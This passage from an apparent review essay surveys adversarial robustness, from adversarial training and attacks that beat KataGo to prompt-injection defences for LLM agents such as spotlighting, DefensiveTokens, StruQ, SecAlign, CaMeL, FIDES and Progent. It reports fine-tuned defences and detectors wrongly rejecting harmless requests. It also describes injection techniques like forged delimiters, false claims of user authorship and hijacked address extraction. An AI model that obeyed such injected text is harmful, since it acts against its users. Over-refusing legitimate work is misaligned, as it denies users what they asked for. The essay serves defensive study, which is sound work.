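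The main learned defence is adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data as the classifier learns. Madry and colleagues developed its standard form in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state the objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is a classifier with adjustable weights θ. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all images. The attacker chooses a change δ from a permitted set S, which usually lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The inner "max" finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer "min" adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible on average.

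Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so the training program approximates it. It starts with a small random change, works out for each pixel which direction raises the loss, and moves the pixel by 2 in that direction. If the total change exceeds 8, the program cuts it back to 8. It repeats this ten times, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier does better on the altered image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

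Many other defences looked just as good when first published. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of a group of recent defences with attacks designed for each. Many of these defences only hid which changes to an input would raise the model's loss, and an attacker could estimate that in another way. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes a long cycle in which researchers design defences against particular attacks that don't resist other kinds. Adversarial training held up better than most other defences.

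Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far it improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E, a constant here, remains. Their best network was trained on 300 million images, which is beyond this range of data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, it classified 74% of attacked images correctly, 3 percentage points above the previous record. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%. People also reach only about 90%, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Training a network to that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds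 of millions of times as many as their best network used.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 review of the main public leaderboard, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 75.28% accuracy on attacked images. That classifier scores 93.6% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Of the 186 robust models in the review, only two did better on unaltered images than an ordinary model of matching design, both by less than half a percentage point.

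These classifiers also face an unusually limited attacker, because the set S is small and the defender knows it in advance. An attacker who writes a hostile newsletter can put anything in it, so a developer has no obvious S to train against.

### Average play and the worst case

Sutton's examples measure average performance, such as how well a program plays normal opponents or recognises ordinary speech. Security depends on the worst input an attacker can find. A filter that judges 99.9% of emails correctly has an excellent average, but an attacker who finds one spam email it misses can send that email to everybody.

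Go is a good test of whether strong average performance protects against the worst case. It is one of Sutton's examples, its programs are far stronger than any human player, and they have trained against an opponent from the start. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which is the kind of safe limit that *The Sweet Lesson* asks for.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. An attacker could query KataGo's network for how it would play in any position, but could not see its weights. The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

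The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

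This "cyclic" attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the unpatched version still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. The attacker played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and used the same trick without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

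KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using much more search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack was much harder to remove than the passing trick, which people had been able to patch by hand.

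Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to defend KataGo, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. With a modest amount of search, each new defender won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker, using 26% as much compute, still won 42% of games against the last defender at a very high search setting. A fresh attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The original cyclic attacker had easily beaten an undefended KataGo at 4,096. Adversarial training and search together therefore made some attacks much harder but did not make KataGo safe.

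Changing the type of neural network did not solve the problem either. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and reduced the cyclic attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. This was a static test on 24 existing games, and a newly trained attacker might well do better.

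Most successful attacks on the defended programs were variations on the ring. Human players can explain the danger to a novice in a few words, but KataGo still failed when the shape changed, even after training on many examples. In the terms used earlier, its defence had some growth but poor coverage.

A defender of Sutton's view could still argue that nobody has used enough compute. KataGo's developer devoted only a tiny share of the training games to the cyclic attack, and Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make the program take too much compute to exploit. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them, so they recommend developing methods that generate varied attacks with less compute. OpenAI applies a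 similar idea to language models by training an attacking model alongside its defenders.

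## Prompts, filters and fine-tuning on known attacks, 2022 to 2025

The first defences against prompt injection were much simpler than adversarial training, and people proposed them within days of the attack getting its name. Willison (2022) discussed three in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*. A second model could reject incoming text that looked like an injection, and a model could check the output in the same way. The developer could also rearrange the prompt, for example by putting the trusted instruction after the untrusted text.

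Willison argued that none of these defences could make a system secure. If a filter is right 99% of the time, attackers will find the other 1%. A detector built from a language model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to fool it too. Willison's favourite example of such an attack, by Marco Bueno, contained one instruction for the main model and another for the detector.

Willison compared this with SQL injection, where a developer who has made a mistake can apply a fix that is certain to work. If a developer patches one AI filter with another, nobody can tell whether the gap has closed, because nobody fully understands what the models will do. He wanted vendors to offer separate inputs for instructions and data, but suspected this would be very hard to build. In August 2024 he added that most vendors now offered a system prompt, which looks like such a separation but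 doesn't reliably work as one.

Filters also block legitimate text. Some early web forums removed anything that looked like an HTML tag, so their members couldn't discuss HTML. Similarly, a translation service that filters out injections can't translate an article about prompt injection. Willison accepted that a defence that works 95% of the time could be enough for some applications, and he suggested asking a person to approve dangerous actions.

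Willison has since become more positive about trained models, but he still doesn't rely on them. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), he credits the AI companies' training with making attacks much harder, though he wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he objects that protections relying on AI are non-deterministic and says he wants coding agents to run in a sandbox.

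That post was about a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that most users would get it automatically. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had slipped into the session, while the classifier would have blocked 89% of such commands. Willison agreed that the classifier was better than constantly asking people for approval, which somewhat weakens his own suggestion from 2022. But he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, written later that month, Willison (2026) again recommends a sandbox.

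Non-determinism doesn't seem to be quite the right objection, because a list of forbidden phrases gives the same answer every time and attackers still get round it. The advantage of a sandbox is that people can work out beforehand what it will block. Willison's 2022 argument is a good one against treating a filter as a guarantee, but people still have to measure how much harder a filter makes an attack.

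### Changing the prompt

The simplest defence for the email assistant is a sentence in its system prompt warning the model that emails may contain instructions and that it must not follow them. This works only if the model gives the warning more weight than the text that comes later. The assistant in Irarrázaval's public challenge had such a warning, which listed four things it must never do because of an email, such as revealing credentials or running code. Willison reports that nobody extracted the secret. But the underlying model was Claude Opus 4.6, a recent model from a company that trains against injection, and the challenge didn't include the same assistant without the warning, so the result doesn't show how much the four rules helped.

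Developers also put delimiters, such as a row of symbols, before and after untrusted text like an email, and told the model to treat everything in between as data. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can type it and continue as though the email had ended. Choosing a random delimiter for each request prevents this, as do reserved marker tokens like those in OpenAI's message format.

Willison (2025) quoted Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's criticism that attackers include their own delimiters and claim priority for their instructions. Reserved tokens address forged delimiters, but not Schneier and Raghavan's more basic point that language models have no mechanism for marking what a token is allowed to do.

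Another early method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last thing the model reads is legitimate. It relies on the model giving extra weight to recent text. An agent that opens twenty pages needs the reminder after each one. The method also does little against an injection that is compatible with the request. For example, repeating "summarise my morning's messages" doesn't contradict the baker's instruction to finish the summary with a recommendation.

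Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, marks all of the untrusted text. In one version, the software replaces every space with an unusual character, so "fresh bread daily" becomes "fresh^bread^daily", and the system prompt tells the model never to obey text marked this way. An attacker can't escape by closing a delimiter because the marking runs through every sentence. Another version encodes the untrusted text in a scheme such as Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The text then looks nothing like a command, but only a capable model can decode it accurately. In both versions, the model still has to understand the text without obeying any instructions in it.

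Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut attack success on GPT models from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on legitimate tasks. They tested it against fixed attacks, and attackers who later adapted to the method succeeded far more often.

All these methods rely on a person finding the right words or markings. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried learning them through training instead. They put five new tokens in front of the input and, without changing the model itself, adjusted the roughly 20,000 numbers that represent those tokens until the model ignored the injections in a set of examples. A developer can add the tokens when security matters and leave them out otherwise.

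They tested the tokens on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. On the largest test set, which had over 31,000 samples and used attacks designed by hand, the average attack success rate was 0.24% with the tokens and over 11% with three defences based on ordinary prompts. They then tried a stronger attack, in which a program uses the model's weights to optimise the injection. This succeeded 95.2% of the time with no defence, about 70% with the best of the ordinary prompts, and 48.8% with the learned tokens.

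Learned tokens did at least 45 times better against fixed attacks than written prompts placed in the same position, in front of the input. Against an optimised attack, they lowered the attack's success rate by less than a third relative to written prompts, and nearly half of the attacks still worked. Sutton's argument about learning and hand-written rules would predict the learned tokens' advantage, but the results also show that a good score on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

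### Filters and trained detectors

A filter checks the email before the model sees it. One kind measures perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a text:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ).

The text x has n tokens, p is the probability the model assigns to token x_i given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and at 1 in 5,000 it is 5,000. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

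Perplexity filters are useful against optimised attacks that try one replacement token after another, because these attacks usually produce nonsense. In their SecPO paper, Chen and colleagues say that the filters stop such text easily. But an attacker can avoid them by writing ordinary English, such as the request to recommend a bakery, which has an ordinary perplexity. The filters may also flag legitimate emails, because these contain tracking codes, tables and part numbers that a language model may rate as very improbable.

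Companies also trained classifiers on examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta released a small classifier called Prompt Guard, and Microsoft sells a service, Prompt Shields, that checks users' messages and the documents they supply. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the detectors Lakera Guard and ProtectAI v2 as classifiers supplemented by hand-written patterns or rules.

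A detector has to judge whether something is an attack from little more than the text itself, which is often impossible. "Please forward this to Maria" is a normal request from the user's manager but could be an attempt to steal information if a stranger wrote it. Attacks are also rare, so most of what a detector blocks may be harmless. If an assistant reads 1,000 emails, one of them hostile, a detector that wrongly blocks 9% of harmless text will block about 90 legitimate emails and catch at most one attack. The operator can make the detector less sensitive, but then more attacks get through.

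Li and colleagues measured how often five detectors blocked harmless prompts. They tested the detectors on nearly 4,000 ordinary prompts, 113 prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, and the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Prompts with trigger words blocked | Same prompts without those words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
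| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper says that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from the rise in Lakera Guard's false refusal rate from 9.1% to 58.5%, but the two rates were measured on different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set contained three trigger words. Removing the trigger words is a better test of their effect. Doing so lowered Lakera Guard's rate by only 11 percentage points, so most of the increase must have another cause. ProtectAI v2's rate fell by 30 points, which is strong evidence that it reacts to particular words.

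Prompt Guard 2 looks best in the table, but these tests contain no attacks, so they don't measure how many it misses. A detector that never blocked anything would score zero in every column. Lakera is the company for which Rojas-Carulla wrote his essay about learned defences replacing fixed rules. Its detector's mistakes don't refute his argument, but they show that a product can include a trained classifier and still behave rather like a list of suspicious words.

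### Training on fixed examples

OpenAI tried to make the model itself respect the order of authority among roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), whose lead author Eric Wallace later worked on GPT-Red, describes how the researchers generated training conversations containing instructions of different rank. They trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request that an email assistant write in Spanish. If the instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

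Unlike a warning in the prompt, this training doesn't require the developer to foresee each conflict. OpenAI reported that it made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust in its tests, and that the improvement extended to kinds of attack left out of the training. Chen, Wang and colleagues list GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that later used this kind of hierarchy.

StruQ, from a Berkeley group that includes the lead author of SecPO, uses only two ranks. The developer sends the trusted request and the untrusted data in separate kinds of message, with reserved tokens between them. The separation by itself is just another label, so the researchers also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples contain injections in the data, and their target answers carry out the trusted request and ignore the injection.

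DefensiveTokens borrowed StruQ's training recipe, which starts with 51,000 instruction examples. The recipe leaves half of them unchanged, which helps the model remain useful, and adds injections to the rest. These injections use only two attack designs, equally often, so the model sees nearly 13,000 examples of each.

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer without directly lowering that of a wrong one. Its successor, SecAlign, does both. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the baker's newsletter, which now contains an instruction to name the capital of France. The better answer is the summary and the worse one is "Paris". The loss for this pair, as Chen and colleagues give it in the SecPO paper, is

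L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here x is the whole input, including the request and the newsletter with its injection. The answer that ignores the injection is y_w (w for "win"), and the one that follows it is y_l (l for "lose"). π_θ is the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, and π_θ(y_w | x) is the probability that it writes exactly y_w in response to x, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. π_ref is a fixed copy of the original, undefended model. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began.

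The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers choose β, a positive number. A larger β makes the loss level off after smaller changes in probability, which keeps the model closer to the original.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of "Paris". The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. If the summary becomes ten times as likely and "Paris" a million times less likely, the loss falls to 0.18. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

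Meta SecAlign applies the method without human-written answers. For each example, a program inserts the instruction from a second, randomly chosen example into the first example's data. The undefended model then produces y_w by responding to the first example without the injection, and y_l by responding to the second example alone. Both answers are therefore in the model's own style, which Chen, Wang and colleagues found crucial for preserving usefulness when they trained other defences.

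The SecAlign paper reported attack success below 10%, even against attacks much more sophisticated than those used in training. Meta SecAlign, the trained defence mentioned earlier, did similarly well on static tests, but adaptive attacks then defeated it. SecPO later changed the loss so that it no longer compares the trained model with an insecure copy on injected inputs.

The DPO loss has no term for where an instruction came from. It falls whenever the model gives more probability to the summary and less to "Paris", for whatever reason. The model may have learned to ignore instructions in the data, or to ignore anything that looks like the inserted instructions. Both give the same answers on the training examples.

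### Why role labels fail to bind

Years of training on labelled conversations have not taught models to use the labels. Ye and colleagues propose that this is because the label and the style almost always agree in ordinary conversations, since text labelled as the user's also sounds like a user. Their experiments suggest that models represent both cues with the same internal signal, and that style influences it more when the cues conflict.

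They tested this by removing all the role labels from their short conversation about gardening. Their probes still rated the reasoning passages 83% likely to be the model's own reasoning, only slightly below the 85% with correct labels. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is roughly what an agent faces when somebody hides a command in a web page. Across four open models, the probes rated this text 76% to 88% likely to come from the user and never more than 20% likely to come from a tool.

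A false statement in plain words can have a similar effect on the model's internal state, even though the attacker has no access to the real role label. The researchers wrapped the same command in 212 different introductions, 24% of which claimed that the user had written it. When they ranked the wrapped commands by how strongly the probes identified them as user text, all of the top 5% had introductions that made this claim.

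The further a passage was from the start of the input, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and inserting extra system labels didn't help. This may explain why long system prompts lose some of their authority, and it is another reason not to rely on a warning in the last line of one.

But a model that mistakes an injected command for the user's doesn't necessarily obey it. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page, without forged reasoning, agents followed them at most 2% of the time, apart from one small model at 26%. The researchers think the models had memorised common attacks. They point out that this kind of resistance also harms legitimate use, because a model that can't tell who is speaking will also distrust the user. For example, if it has learned to distrust any request to send a file elsewhere, it will hesitate when the user makes that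 request.

The probes covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion weights, so larger commercial models may separate roles better. But Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the general idea in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They examined whether fine-tuned models had learned to distinguish roles or had memorised known triggers, and found that the models often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close a passage was to the start of the input. More varied training examples reduced this reliance, but mostly by correcting individual shortcuts one at a time.

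### Harmless requests that fine-tuned models rejected

If a defence has learned a shortcut, it should also reject harmless text that fits the shortcut. Li and colleagues tested for this in versions of two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral, fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, with no attack in either, and asked the model to answer both. The questions came from three existing collections. The largest, MMLU, supplied 1,204 questions on 57 subjects. The table shows how often the models failed to answer an MMLU question.

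| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The rejection rate for a harmless task placed late in the prompt thus rose from below 10% to as much as 90%. Llama 3 with StruQ answered the second question correctly 5% of the time, compared with 62% for the undefended model. The same pattern appeared in the other two collections, usually less strongly. On 100 difficult science questions, for instance, SecAlign raised Mistral's rejection rate for the second question from 16% to 74%.

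The 90% figure for Llama 3 arguably reflects correct behaviour, because the prompt put the second question in the separate message for untrusted data, where StruQ had trained the model not to obey requests. Mistral's prompt put both questions in the trusted instruction, and the rates still reached 62.2% and 89.6%. Those two results are better evidence that the defences had taught the model to treat whatever comes late in the prompt as untrusted.

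The researchers also defined "rejection" broadly, counting any response from which they couldn't extract an answer, so a model that answered the first question and then stopped had "rejected" the second. Their descriptions differ on whether the undefended models saw the questions in pairs or one at a time. In a further test that helps with this problem, they gave Mistral 173 sets of five questions. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

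Li and colleagues also claim that the defences generalise poorly to subjects missing from their training, because average accuracy fell on all three collections. This seems largely to repeat their result from the test with paired questions, where the defended models skipped many of the second questions. Three of the four averages they report for the defended models match the averages from that test, apart from rounding. Accuracy on the first question is more informative. On MMLU it fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, a substantial loss of utility even without any effect of position.

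The evidence about trigger words is weaker for the fine-tuned models than for the detectors. Li and colleagues tested whether the models would misclassify harmless prompts as injections. The SecAlign version of Llama 3 wrongly flagged none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of those with trigger words, but the undefended model's rate also rose, from 2.2% to 7.1%. The SecAlign version of Mistral flagged none of the prompts with trigger words. Classifying injections is also a different task from the one SecAlign trains a model to do.

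To explain the shortcuts, Li and colleagues describe training data in which each prompt x has a label z, either "attack" or "harmless". Let φ(x) be some surface feature of the prompt, such as whether a request comes near the end. They expect a shortcut when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. If every attack in the training set comes at the end and no harmless request does, position alone predicts the label perfectly. Intent may be harder to recognise, and a model that learned to recognise it would get no better score. StruQ and SecAlign train on answers and don't use such labels, but the same reasoning applies, because the right answer in their examples always leaves out the inserted instruction.

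A defence trained on only a few kinds of attack can therefore amount to a list of patterns. It is still better than a list of forbidden phrases because it can recognise rewordings, and SecAlign resisted some attacks not included in its training. But training for longer on 13,000 examples of one attack design mainly teaches the model that design more thoroughly. More compute will help much only if the training also includes new kinds of attack.

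Researchers can add some of that variety by hand. Meta SecAlign inserts its instructions at the beginning of the data half the time and at the end the other half, which makes position a less reliable clue. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, which would penalise a model for rejecting text because of its appearance. In both cases a researcher has to notice the shortcut before designing examples against it, much as someone writing a keyword filter has to notice each new wording.

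## Restricting what an agent can do: separation, data labels and policies

Filters and fine-tuning try to stop the model from obeying the instructions in the newsletter. Other defences are built on the assumption that it will sometimes obey them, and limit what can happen next. They put a reference monitor, the small piece of checking code that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972, between the model and its tools. Deciding what the monitor should allow is hard, because an email assistant has to be able to send email to be useful.

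### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads text from untrusted sources. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the developer assumes an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them.

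Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model, which can send mail, requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model, and the controller fills in the real text and stores the result as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary.

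Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to sort an email into "invoice", "meeting" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of those three words and pass it on. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but can't use it to pass on a new instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be awkward to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste all the effort. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the user, for instance by persuading her to paste encoded text that secretly contains her private messages into the attacker's website. He doubted that asking users to approve each action would help much, because they would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's later study of paid testers supports him on this last point.

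### CaMeL, step by step

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described a flaw in this design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can write in the notes can tell it to return a different one. The privileged model's plan is still correct, but the document goes to the attacker because the model sends it to whatever address the variable holds.

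CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the mechanism. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified version would be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
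title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The model writes all five lines before any software opens the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a sixth line. This resembles a prepared statement, and it avoids David C's objection to that comparison because the planning model never receives the data.

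A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and the people allowed to read them. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address, which must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags `address` and `title` as derived from the notes. It also fetches the document, which has its own tags.

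The interpreter checks a policy before it runs the last line. In Willison's example, the policy always lets the assistant read email but lets it send email only to addresses on the user's list of trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the list, the software can ask her to approve the email.

Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the notes telling the assistant to email every file to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads the sentence, and it has no tools, so it can't send the files. A cleverer attacker tells the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's. This attack defeats the two-model pattern, but CaMeL's policy catches it because the address isn't on the list.

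But an attacker can also supply a false value that the policy permits. For example, a supplier who wants Bob to use last year's price list could change the title in the notes. Bob is a trusted recipient and may read the old price list, so every check passes and he gets the wrong document. A stricter policy could block a payroll file that Bob isn't entitled to read, but no rule about sources and recipients can determine which price list he asked for.

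The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is not yet solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests. Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. He was still nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he has trouble with them himself despite two decades in application security.

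### Labels that combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, which means labelling data by source and sensitivity, carrying the labels through every computation, and blocking actions that the labels forbid. A Microsoft system called FIDES sets out the rules for combining labels more explicitly. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data x and y, the result gets

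integrity(x, y) = T if x and y are both T, and U otherwise

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if only the user and her dentist may read one email, and only the user, her manager and a colleague may read another, then only the user may read a summary of both.

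FIDES checks two main policies before a tool runs. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This second policy limits the damage from an injection, because even a hijacked assistant can't send the dentist's message to a stranger, but it doesn't stop the injection from influencing the assistant.

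These rules severely limit what an ordinary agent can do. The model's whole conversation is one input, so the first untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, turning on the checks reduced its completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program.

FIDES reduces this loss by hiding only the data that would worsen the conversation's label. It stores that data in variables, as Willison proposed, and the model can still read an email's trusted fields directly. If the model needs information from a hidden field, it can send a question to a quarantined model and receive the answer in another variable.

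Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on the hidden text. Suppose the user wants the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them contains a meeting request. The quarantined model checks for a request, and FIDES can force it to answer the planning model with only "yes" or "no". The policy can treat an answer that short as safe enough to act on. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names into a variable, and the assistant uses that variable to create the entry. An attacker could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but couldn't use the yes-or-no answer to make the assistant send an email.

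Labels also don't cover what someone can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant writes to a plumber only when the user's private calendar shows she is at home, the plumber learns something about the calendar even if the message contains nothing from it. Preventing this would require blocking most outgoing messages once the assistant had read anything private, so Costa and colleagues settled for a weaker property that covers direct copying of data.

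With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. Two of their choices make this result less impressive. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a kind of field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. They also reviewed AgentDojo's scoring by hand and removed the three successes it had recorded against FIDES. Across all the systems they tested, the successes they removed included cases where the policy permitted the action or the attack only changed text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, as one would expect from correctly written checking code.

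### A separate policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent itself. Its policies are lists of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. A rule might allow `read_emails` only for the 20 most recent messages, or `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

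This approach applies least privilege to each request. An assistant asked to write to Alice needs permission to send email, but granting that permission would be dangerous if it only had to summarise the inbox. People can't write a separate policy for every request by hand, so a language model drafts each one from the user's words before the agent reads anything else.

Some tasks require permissions that the agent's first policy doesn't grant. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read the inbox and post messages. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both requests for more permission come from text that a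 tool returned.

Progent's policy model can propose a change after each step, and a program called an SMT solver, which checks logical conditions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the software accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Limiting Slack messages to Alice passes this test, while adding permission to send email fails it and needs approval. Even an injection that completely compromises the policy model can therefore only narrow the agent's permissions unless someone approves an extension. The solver cannot determine whether an extension is legitimate. Alice's list and the stranger's injection both fail the test, so a person or some other rule has to distinguish them.

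With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that utility held up. The test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every extension of the agent's permissions. This showed that the defence could work without a vigilant human, but it also meant that the solver's guarantee did not apply, and the 1.0% depended on GPT-4o's judgement about which permissions to add after reading potentially hostile text.

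In another setting, the policy was drafted from the user's request and never changed, and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Letting the software tighten the policy but not extend it gave the lowest attack success rate of any automatic setting. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every extension. Only 6% of the proposed changes were extensions, so the reviewer had little to check, which should make people less likely to click "OK" without reading.

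Like CaMeL, Progent can't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who manipulates an agent into preferring one product over other valid choices. They also exclude attacks that only affect what the agent writes, which would include the bakery recommendation.

### Rules simple enough to remember

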